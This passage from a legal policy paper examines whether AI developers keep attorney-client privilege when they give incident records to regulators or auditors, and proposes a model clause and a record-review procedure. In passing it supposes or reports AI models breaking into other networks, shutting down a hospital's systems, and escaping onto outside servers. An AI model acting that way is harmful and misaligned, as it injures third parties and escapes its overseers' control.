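| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act (2005) | Safety analysis that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organization | Civil plaintiffs and most authorities | Medical records and records kept separately |

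The bank law is the simplest. It applies to information that a bank submits "for any purpose in the course of any supervisory or regulatory process," as quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*. The bank does not need a confidentiality agreement. The law does not make a loan file privileged, so a customer can still demand the file from the bank.

The banking statute's weakness was that it listed the regulators it covered. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010 without adding it to the list. American Banker's *Banks Fear Confidentiality of Data Shared with CFPB* reported that banks worried plaintiffs would argue they had waived privilege over anything they gave the new bureau. The bureau wrote its own rule, *Privileges not affected by disclosure to the CFPB* in the Code of Federal Regulations, but plaintiffs could have questioned whether an agency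 can change privilege law by itself. Congress eventually added the bureau to the list. New York's AI office is about as new as the bureau was then, so an AI statute should define the protected agencies by what they do instead of listing them.

A clause like this may also encourage regulators to ask for more, because a bank that keeps its privilege against private plaintiffs has one less reason to refuse an examiner. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes that examiners can demand privileged records at all, so the clause has not settled that question.

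The 2015 law covers technical data about cyberattacks and ways of stopping them. This data rarely contains legal advice, so the no-waiver clause probably matters less than the limits on government use. No federal, state or local government can use the data to bring an enforcement action over a company's lawful activities.

The law is also close to expiring. It lapsed on October 1, 2025, and Congress revived it six weeks later, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that a stopgap keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, and that industry groups want an extension through 2035. Senator Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Under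 the U.S. Code, information that companies share before the law expires stays protected, but information they share during a lapse may not be.

The 2022 law gives the strongest protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, no court or regulator can receive an incident report in evidence, and plaintiffs cannot obtain it from the company. The same protection covers drafts and emails written for "the sole purpose" of preparing the report, so an engineer's timeline that the company also used to repair its systems would still be discoverable. Regulators generally cannot base an enforcement action on information they have only from the report, though federal agencies may use that information to investigate crimes arising from the incident.

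Companies do not yet have to file these reports. The final rule was still awaiting White House review on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The statute gives voluntary reports the same no-waiver protection, so an AI developer whose model has broken into another company's network may already be able to report the break-in without waiving privilege.

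Patient-safety reporting works differently because the hospital usually sends its analysis to a private organization, which studies errors from many hospitals and cannot punish anyone. The Act makes the analysis privileged even if no lawyer took part, with a narrow exception for evidence of a crime. Hospitals have tried to stretch this protection, but in 2017 the Florida Supreme Court held that a hospital could not use the Act to withhold incident reports that state law required it to make. An AI law modeled on the Act would need a similar limit, or developers might send embarrassing records to a sympathetic safety organization to keep them privileged.

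### Records shown to a private auditor

A company usually loses attorney-client privilege over a memo if it shows the memo to its outside auditor, because the auditor's role is not to help it get legal advice. However, the company normally loses work-product protection only if it discloses the material to an opponent or to someone likely to pass it to one.

The auditor's own papers have little protection. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the IRS wanted an accounting firm's analysis of how much extra tax its client, the oil company Amerada Hess, might owe. A lower court had created a special protection for such papers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it, reasoning that an independent auditor is a "public watchdog" with duties to investors, unlike a lawyer, who is a client's loyal adviser.

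The government relied on that description in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010). During a tax lawsuit with Dow Chemical, it subpoenaed three documents from Deloitte, Dow's auditor. Dow's lawyers and staff had written two of them. The third was Deloitte's own memo about a meeting where Dow's lawyer had discussed the prospect of litigation. The D.C. Circuit held that Dow had not lost protection for its two documents by showing them to Deloitte. It reasoned that an auditor can be a watchdog without being its client's opponent, and that Deloitte was not going to sue Dow over the taxes. Deloitte also had a professional duty to keep clients' information confidential. The court added that Deloitte's memo could contain Dow's work product even though Deloitte had written it, and sent the memo back for the trial judge to read.

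An AI developer could use *Deloitte* to protect the security firm's report after showing it to an auditor, but probably not to protect every part of the liability memo. The argument also depends on the auditor keeping the records confidential. Financial auditors have long-standing confidentiality rules, but AI evaluators often negotiate the right to publish. If a contract or an audit law such as Illinois's lets the auditor pass the records to a state office that could sue the developer, a court may treat showing them to the auditor as showing them to an opponent. The contract should therefore let the auditor report its conclusions to the state without attaching the developer's work product.

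### A model clause for AI safety records

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act provides that a developer keeps privilege when it files an incident report. Both exempt the reports from public records laws, but an injured person can still argue that the developer waived privilege over legal advice in the report. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, however, as passed, let the attorney general demand developers' documentation and provided that handing it over would not waive attorney-client privilege or work-product protection.

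A clause for AI safety records could read:

1. A developer that gives a privileged record to a public body responsible for AI safety keeps the privilege against everyone else, in every federal and state court. The same applies to an auditor that the law requires the developer to hire.
2. The public body may share the record with another that agrees in writing to keep it confidential. Neither sharing the record nor describing it in official notes ends the privilege.
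3. Nobody may publish the record or file it in open court unless the developer agrees or a judge allows it.
4. This clause does not protect facts, test results, transcripts, system logs or any other record that was not already privileged.
5. If a privileged record is the only source of a fact about the incident or an earlier warning, the developer must state that fact in a separate document, which people suing over the incident can obtain.
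6. A developer that relies on the record in a lawsuit, or on the public body's opinion of it, must show it to the other side.
7. This clause does not require a developer to hand over a privileged record.

The first sentence follows the bank law but leaves out ordinary prosecutors, because a company that shows prosecutors a memo is usually seeking lenient treatment, while a safety agency may need it to prevent another incident. The rule on sharing resembles a U.S. Code provision that lets federal agencies exchange such material without affecting anyone's privilege. It covers official notes because states differ on whether examiners' records are secret. Michigan's highest court, for example, has held that bank examiners can testify about what they found, according to *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended*. The third rule is meant to prevent what happened to Qwest's documents.

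The clause would work everywhere only if Congress enacted it. A state clause might protect the memo from injured people suing under that state's law, but not from shareholders suing under federal securities law, because federal privilege law applies to those suits.

### What injured people would lose

Suppose an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers and several patients are harmed while waiting for treatment. They sue the developer, which has already given its liability memo and the security firm's report to a safety agency. In the memo, a lawyer reminds managers that an engineer warned them in March about the safeguard that failed, and says a jury would probably find they were reckless to ignore her.

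In most courts today, the patients could get the memo because the developer chose to disclose it. A judge might let the developer black out the lawyer's prediction about the jury, but the patients would still have a document showing that managers knew of the danger. Under the model clause, they would not get the memo, but they could get the engineer's March email and question her and the managers under oath. If she had given the warning only in conversation, the developer would have to disclose the warning in a separate document.

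The patients would lose the lawyer's blunt account of what managers knew, which could be persuasive evidence for punitive damages. They would also lose bargaining power, since a company may settle quickly to keep such a memo from a jury. Proving the same facts through testimony takes longer and costs more, and managers may say they do not remember the warning. Meanwhile, the agency might settle with the developer based on a document the patients had never seen.

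The security firm's report would be a smaller loss, because the patients could still obtain it by showing a substantial need.

Boggs would say that the patients had lost nothing, because without the clause the developer would have kept both documents from the agency. That is true of a cautious developer but not of one that would have cooperated anyway, as Qwest did, and nobody knows how many developers are of each kind. The clause still seems worth having for a safety agency, because the memo might help the agency find a dangerous safeguard that other hospitals rely on. But those already harmed would bear the burden, so the duty to disclose facts separately should not be negotiable.

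The patients would lose much more if a legislature copied the 2022 reporting law. They could not obtain the developer's incident report or any timeline written solely to prepare it, and those might be the earliest accounts of what the agent did.

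## A pre-disclosure procedure worked through with numbers

An AI regulator that wants a developer's incident records could use a seven-step procedure that combines the safeguards courts have tried. Its core is the D.C. Circuit's remand order in the Rayburn case, which stopped the government from reading anything while Jefferson made his privilege claims. That order did not release undisputed papers early or discourage weak claims, so the procedure adds steps to do both.

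| Step | Choice to make | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy everything, unread | Who holds the copy and who can open it | Missing files, or a file that someone opened early |
| 2. Release technical records at once | Which systems count as technical | Lawyers' names turn up in the released files |
| 3. Developer claims privilege over the rest by a deadline, with a privilege log | How long it gets, and what happens to records it has not reviewed | Hundreds of claims arrive on the last day with the same description |
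| 4. Neutral reviewer decides disputes | Who the reviewer is and who pays | A growing backlog |
| 5. Reviewer checks a random sample of claims | How many to check, and how many failures trigger a full review | Most of the sampled claims fail |
| 6. Penalties for bad claims | How to tell a bad claim from an honest mistake | The developer repeats a kind of claim that the reviewer has rejected |
| 7. Clawback of privileged records released by mistake | How long the developer has to ask | Investigators' questions follow the contents of a record they returned |

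Suppose the regulator asks for 200,000 records, of which 2 percent, or 4,000, are privileged. The developer's lawyers recognize 95 percent of the privileged records and wrongly claim privilege over 3 percent of the others. They then withhold 3,800 privileged records and 5,880 ordinary ones, and mistakenly disclose the other 200 privileged records. These rates are assumptions, and published studies support only some of them.

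The lawyers in this example judge 97 percent of the ordinary records correctly, yet 61 percent of their 9,680 privilege claims are wrong. There are 49 ordinary records for every privileged one, so a 3 percent error rate on the ordinary records produces more wrong claims than correct ones. A regulator that finds this many wrong claims should not assume that the developer acted in bad faith.

### Copying and early release

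The regulator could hold an encrypted copy of the records while the neutral reviewer holds the key, so neither the regulator nor the developer can open the copy alone. Both sides should also get a list of hashes, short codes computed from each file's contents. If someone alters a file, its hash will no longer match the list.

A running system keeps producing records, so the regulator has to set a time for the first copy and ask for daily additions. It should also require the developer to keep the model's weights in a form that still runs. METR's investigators could not question the main model in the Hugging Face hack because OpenAI had deactivated it. Somebody should also check that the copied files open. In AI Act cases, the European Commission treats an unusable file as not received, although it must give the developer a reasonable time to fix the problem.

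The second step saves the most time because the developer can sort records by system instead of one at a time. Agent transcripts, system logs and test scores come from known systems, so the developer can search them for its lawyers' names, hold back any written comments that match, and release everything else within a day or two. The model weights cannot be privileged, but a stolen copy could be dangerous, so the regulator should inspect them on the developer's premises.

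Suppose 150,000 of the 200,000 records come from technical systems and none of them are privileged. Twenty lawyers who each review 50 records an hour would need 25 eight-hour days to review the full set, but just over six to review the remaining 50,000. If wrongful claims are spread evenly across the ordinary records, leaving the technical records out of the review reduces the number of ordinary records withheld from 5,880 to 1,380.

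Fifty records an hour may be too optimistic. Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* cites a large review in which 225 attorneys averaged 14.8 documents an hour each, though they were checking for relevance as well as privilege, which takes longer. At that speed, the twenty lawyers would need about 84 working days to review everything, or 21 after the early release.

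### Claims, disputes and samples

The developer should release records in batches as it reviews them, starting with those closest to the incident. Any records it has not reviewed by the final deadline could go to a filter team, as Judge Wood ordered in the Cohen case. The regulator also needs a rule for extensions. Under the European Commission's regulation, a developer must request an extension before the deadline passes and give reasons. The Commission considers whether the extra time would harm its investigation.

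A log with 9,680 entries may not be much use. *Relativity aiR for Privilege* (2025), a white paper from the document-review firm Cimplifi, quotes the former magistrate judge Andrew Peck, who said that a typical log had perhaps 50 to 100 entries when he became a judge in 1995. Logs may now have 10,000 or more, he said, and are "often useless to the other side." The developer's software can fill in dates, senders and recipients. Its lawyers could then write one explanation for each group of similar records, and a separate one for any record the regulator questions.

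The neutral reviewer should read the records the regulator disputes and a random sample of the rest, rather than every claim. Reading all 9,680 claims would take about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks, at 50 records an hour, and about 654 hours, or 16 weeks, at 14.8 an hour.

Checking a sample of 100 claims takes two to seven hours. In the example, the sample would contain about 61 bad claims, give or take roughly 10, which is precise enough to justify a wider check. Sampling is much worse at finding privileged records that the developer released by mistake. Only 200 of the 190,320 released records are privileged, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain one on average, and about a third of such samples would contain none.

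The developer can better look for its own mistakes by searching the released records for the names of lawyers and law firms, and for copies of anything on its privilege log. If it withheld one copy of an email and released another, at least one decision was wrong. Searching for copies is especially useful when software sorts the records. Relativity, which sells an AI tool for privilege review, warns in *Privilege results fields* that the tool may score duplicate documents slightly differently.

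A neutral reviewer who uses AI should reach her own decision before she reads the software's explanation, because a fluent explanation can persuade her to check the record less carefully. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* criticizes a study of AI document review in which the tool's reasoning changed an expert's mind in 16 of 151 close calls. The expert may have corrected real mistakes, but the study measured the accuracy of the tool's labels, not of its reasoning.

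### Penalties and clawback

A developer usually has more to lose by releasing a privileged record than by withholding an ordinary one. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, by Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, accounts for both mistakes by multiplying the probability of each by its cost and adding the results for each record. If the total is more than the cost of having a person read the record, a person should read it.

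They give the example of a lawyer who thinks that releasing one privileged document carries a 2 percent chance of a $100,000 settlement. The expected cost is $2,000, while a manual review costs about $5. Without a penalty for withholding ordinary records, a developer has a reason to claim privilege over any record with the slightest chance of being privileged. A $100 charge for each bad claim would make claiming worthwhile only for records with at least a 5 percent chance of being privileged. A $2,000 charge would raise that threshold to 50 percent.

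A charge that high would lead the developer to release some records that were in fact privileged, and it would punish honest mistakes. It makes more sense to charge the developer for the reviewer's time whenever a claim fails, and to keep heavier penalties for claims that no careful lawyer would make, such as one over a routine test score. A developer that keeps making such claims could lose the right to review its remaining records first. It should keep the privilege in records it claimed correctly, because otherwise the regulator would read legal advice that the procedure was supposed to protect.

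The share of claims that fail is a poor basis for penalties on its own. A rule that no more than one claim in five may fail is stricter than it sounds, because the developer in the example could satisfy it only by wrongly claiming fewer than 0.5 percent of its ordinary records. If 6 percent of the records were privileged instead of 2 percent, lawyers with the same error rates would have about a third of their claims fail instead of 61 percent. The reviewer should therefore look at what kinds of claims failed as well as how many.

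Clawback covers the 200 privileged records that the regulator received by mistake. Anyone who notices apparent legal advice should stop reading, lock the file and tell the developer. The regulator should record who read it and what they did next in the investigation, so that the neutral reviewer can judge whether they used it. After learning of the mistake, the developer might have ten working days to ask for a record back. Without a non-waiver clause, injured people might still argue that the developer had lost the privilege.

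A developer could also abuse clawback by asking for an embarrassing record back when it was never privileged. The regulator should be able to send the locked file to the neutral reviewer, who would release it to the investigators if the privilege claim failed.

### Developer first or filter team first

Now suppose a filter team reviews the same 200,000 records before the developer does. Assume it recognizes 90 percent of the privileged records, fewer than the developer's lawyers do, because it knows less about who advised whom. Assume also that it wrongly withholds only 1 percent of the unprivileged records, because it has no interest in keeping them secret.

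| | Developer first | Filter team first | Developer first, with 10% wrongly claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged records that investigators can read | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Privileged records open to any government staff | 200 | 4,000 | 200 |
| Ordinary records withheld | 5,880 | 1,960 | 19,600 |
| Withheld records to check | 9,680 | 5,560 | 23,400 |
| Hours to check them all, at 50 an hour | 194 | 111 | 468 |

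If only exposure to investigators counts as harm, the developer's review protects 200 more privileged records but withholds 3,920 more ordinary ones. Many regulators would consider that a bad trade. If exposure to any official counts, as the Rayburn ruling held for legislative records, the developer's review protects 3,800 more privileged records. The choice between the two procedures depends mainly on how much harm a filter lawyer does by reading a privileged record and telling nobody.

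Oard and colleagues' method for single records can help here too. Let *c* be the harm from withholding one ordinary record, *b* the harm when an investigator reads a privileged one, and *a* the harm when only the filter team reads it. The filter team reads 3,600 privileged records that it does not pass on to investigators. Letting the developer go first therefore does less harm when 3,600*a* + 200*b* exceeds 3,920*c*.

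The next table gives the break-even point, meaning how many times worse it must be for an investigator to read a privileged record than for the developer to withhold an ordinary one. If the actual ratio is higher, the developer should review the records first.

| Harm when only the filter team reads a privileged record | Break-even, 3% wrongly claimed | Break-even, 10% wrongly claimed |
|---|---|---|
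| None | 20 | 88 |
| A tenth of the harm from an investigator reading it | 7 | 32 |
| The same as an investigator reading it | 1 | 5 |

Even a small *a* changes the result a great deal, because the filter team reads so many privileged records. The developer's error rate matters just as much. A regulator that lets the developer review the records first has to keep wrongful privilege claims near 3 percent, or its investigators will lose more than the developer gains.

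These figures count an ordinary record as lost once the developer withholds it, even though the neutral reviewer can release it later. If the later checks released two-thirds of the 5,880 wrongly withheld records, investigators would miss 1,960, the same number as with the filter team. At the 10 percent error rate, the checks would have to release nine-tenths to match the filter team. But nobody can undo a filter lawyer's reading of the liability memo. That difference favors letting the developer go first, except when investigators need the withheld records before the checks are finished.

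The regulator could instead let the developer object before the filter team releases anything. If the developer's lawyers caught 95 percent of the team's mistakes, only 20 privileged records would reach investigators instead of 400. In practice they would probably catch fewer, because a record that confuses one lawyer often confuses another. They would also have to review the 194,440 records the team had cleared, so the filter team would save little time.

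### What published error rates change

The best match for the example is *An Empirical Study of the Application of Machine Learning and Keyword Terms* (Gronvall, Keeling and colleagues, 2019), which examined 8,715,165 documents from a real legal matter. Attorneys had already reviewed the documents and marked 536,788 of them, or 6.2 percent, as privileged. The researchers tested how well a list of more than 5,500 search terms, including lawyers' names and email addresses, would have found those privileged documents.

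The search terms found 94.7 percent of the privileged documents, almost exactly the 95 percent assumed for the developer. But only about a fifth of the documents they flagged were privileged, and they flagged roughly 24 percent of the ordinary ones. For example, a search for words beginning with "priv" also finds "private," and a search for a lawyer's surname also finds other people with that name. In the example, a developer that withheld everything its search terms flagged would withhold about 47,600 ordinary records instead of 5,880. Search terms are therefore suitable for choosing which records a lawyer should read, but not for making the final privilege claims.

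Used that way, the terms could make the procedure much faster. They would flag about 51,400 of the 200,000 records for the developer's lawyers to read, and the regulator would get the other 148,600 at once, including about 210 privileged records. If the lawyers then missed 5 percent of the privileged records they read, about 400 privileged records in all would reach investigators, about as many as with the filter team, but no government employee would read the other 3,600.

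The number of ordinary records withheld is harder to predict. If the lawyers wrongly claimed privilege over 3 percent of the flagged records that were not privileged, they would withhold only about 1,430 of them. Their error rate would probably be higher, though, because flagged records look more like legal advice than unflagged ones do. The result also depends on how well the list of terms suits the company. Gronvall and colleagues describe another matter in which the list left out one law firm's name, and a statistical model later found more than 100 privileged documents that the list had missed.

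In the main study, the same kind of model found 11,090 privileged documents that contained none of the search terms. Reviewers would have had to read 89,687 documents to find them. Used alone, the model would have had to flag about 5 million documents, more than half the collection, to find 95 percent of the privileged ones. Newer AI tools may do better, but these results are a good reason to use software together with search terms.

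The study treats the attorneys' decisions as correct, so it cannot measure their mistakes. Other evidence suggests that people make many. Vinjumur used Enron emails that reviewers had sorted for a 2010 research exercise. The reviewers assessed more than 700 emails twice, and the two decisions conflicted for at least 76, or about one in ten. Most company emails are plainly not privileged, so the reviewers must have disagreed more often about the ones that might be.

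Relativity makes a stronger claim about human error in its customer story *Fortune 100 Telecom Company Cuts Review Time by 80%*. The company says its AI tool found over 5,000 privileged documents that human reviewers had missed in a set of 93,000. Even if every document in the set had been privileged, the reviewers would have missed more than 5 percent of them, so their real miss rate must have been considerably higher. The company also says that the tool found 99 percent of the privileged documents and that 91 percent of the documents it flagged were privileged.

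At that rate, the tool would miss only 40 privileged records in the example. But these are a vendor's marketing figures for one successful project. The 91 percent would probably be lower for a developer with a smaller share of privileged records, because the tool would have more ordinary records to flag by mistake.

Lawyers who have used the tool describe a less automatic process. In Arnold & Porter's *Generative AI for Privilege Review* (2026), a lawyer at the firm reports saving about 75 percent of the cost of having contract attorneys read everything in an antitrust case. The tool marked documents as privileged broadly to avoid missing any, so people had to check many of its decisions. Before it could start, a lawyer spent close to two weeks working out which people, law firms and outside companies in about 500,000 documents were on the client's side. An AI developer could prepare a list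 of these before any incident, and might then meet a much shorter deadline.

Relativity's AI tool also flagged documents more broadly than an older kind of software in a study the company published, which tested relevance rather than privilege. Only 29 percent of the documents the AI tool flagged were relevant, compared with 39 percent for the older software. A regulator should expect the same tradeoff in privilege review, where a developer that sets its tool to miss almost nothing will probably claim privilege over more ordinary records unless a person checks the results.

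Performance can also vary from one set of records to another. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tests a language model on a different privilege, which protects the US government's internal deliberations. It reports that earlier software found at best 78 percent of the protected sentences in the easiest batch of documents and 60 percent in the hardest. Results also changed when software trained on one agency's or reviewer's documents had to sort another's. The same model can also give different answers to the same question. *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* (Huffman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to use that variation to locate privileged documents.

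A developer should therefore test its tool on a random sample of its own records and give the regulator the error rates. The regulator will probably have to require this explicitly. In *Schulte*, a 2026 case, a defendant let Relativity's AI make the final decisions on relevance while lawyers checked samples of each type, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. DLA Piper (2026) interprets the decision to mean that a party need not disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency. A regulator would find it hard to show one without seeing the withheld records.

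None of these studies measures a filter team, so the 90 percent and 1 percent figures used for one are still guesses. An agency that uses a filter team could start collecting better figures by having a neutral reviewer check a random sample of the team's decisions.

### An evaluator with access to live systems

If an evaluator has an employee's level of access, which EU rules allow, they may open a record before anyone can claim privilege over it, so the developer has to claim privilege by folder or mailbox instead of by record. Before the evaluation starts, the developer moves its legal department's files, lawyers' mailboxes and any known legal threads into an area the evaluator's account cannot reach. It gives the evaluator a list of what it has excluded, with a reason for each folder or mailbox.

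The developer could hide ordinary engineering records in the same area, so the neutral reviewer should check a random sample of its contents and anything the developer moves there after the evaluation begins. If the developer relabels a folder of test results as legal on the second day, it probably did so because it did not like where the evaluation was going.

The developer should test the separation before the evaluator arrives. It can put a few harmless documents containing unusual phrases in the legal area, log in with the evaluator's account and search for those phrases. It should also ask any internal AI assistant about them, because the assistant's own search index may contain copies of the files.

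Separation will miss some records. If the developer excluded the same 9,680 records it claimed in the example, 200 privileged ones would remain among the other 190,320. An evaluator who opened 2,000 records at random would find about two of them, but evaluators do not search at random, and a search for the name of an incident is much more likely to find legal advice about it. Evaluators should therefore follow the same rule as in the clawback step. If they report no legal advice over a long evaluation with many searches, they may not be following it.

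The evaluation will produce new legal advice. Engineers will ask the company's lawyers what they may tell the evaluator, and the lawyers will discuss what she has found. The engineers and lawyers need a separate channel for these conversations from the first day. If the evaluator could read their messages, she would learn how the company plans to respond to her.

If a third party keeps a sealed log of what the evaluator opens, that party should be the neutral reviewer, who would unseal the log only in a dispute about a privileged record. Developers have to finish the preparation early because EU rules require them to give access without undue delay.

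### An emergency

When a model has escaped onto outside servers and waiting is dangerous, the technical records will often be enough for engineers to contain it before any privilege review begins.

If they do not, the developer may still have time to review the most urgent records first. Suppose 2,000 emails and messages date from the two days around the escape. Even at 14.8 records an hour each, twenty lawyers could finish them in about seven hours. The regulator could set a deadline of one working day for that group and leave the other 48,000 records on the normal schedule.

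In an emergency that cannot wait seven hours, a filter lawyer may have to read the security firm's report for urgent facts. She should keep a record of what she read and what she passed on. Investigators should not use those facts against the developer until the neutral reviewer has ruled on the report, unless they also got those facts from an unprivileged source.

The regulator may also be able to act without reading anything privileged. Under its AI Act regulation, the European Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and initial evidence of a breach of the Act. If the logs contain that evidence, the Commission can block the model before the dispute over the lawyers' memo is settled. But the order would not remove copies already running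 on someone else's servers.

A regulator might be tempted to call every incident an emergency, so an official outside the investigation should have to approve each use of the emergency exception in writing, name the danger and list the questions the records must answer. The approval could expire after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. A regulator who starts asking what managers knew last spring is no longer using the exception to contain the model.

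### A developer that routes safety work through lawyers

A developer might have its lawyers order every safety test, receive every result and join every discussion of an incident. If it then claimed privilege over 30 percent of its ordinary records, it would withhold 58,800 of them along with 3,800 privileged ones, and 94 percent of its claims would be wrong. Checking all 62,600 would take 1,252 hours at 50 records an hour. A reviewer could find the problem in a day or less by checking a random sample of 100.

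The developer could avoid looking this bad by keeping its best evidence of safety problems out of ordinary records. The regulator should therefore compare the records it receives with those it would expect to exist. If billing and computing logs show that a safety test ran on a particular night, but the developer has released no score for it, the developer should have to say where the score is. A company that used to write an engineering report after every incident and now writes none has probably moved that work to its lawyers.

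Early release is the best defense here, because a routine test, like Premera's audits, remains an ordinary record even when a lawyer orders it. The regulator's rules should define technical records by their content and the system that produced them, not by who asked for them. The developer would have to release a score even if only a law firm had a copy, unless the developer could show that the lawyers had ordered the test solely to give legal advice.

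Software can help with the emails. The tool Arnold & Porter describes has a separate category for documents sent to or from a lawyer in which nobody appears to ask for or give legal advice. The regulator could require the developer to count the records in that category and release each one unless a lawyer explains why it is privileged. Most of the extra work would then fall on developers that routinely copy their lawyers on emails.

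Some of the claims will be valid, however, especially under the D.C. Circuit's generous test in KBR's case, so a neutral reviewer who applies the law correctly may uphold claims over the only full account of an incident. A legislature could address this by requiring developers to keep a factual record of each incident outside the legal department. The regulator could then penalize a developer that had no such record to release, without having to win an argument about privilege.
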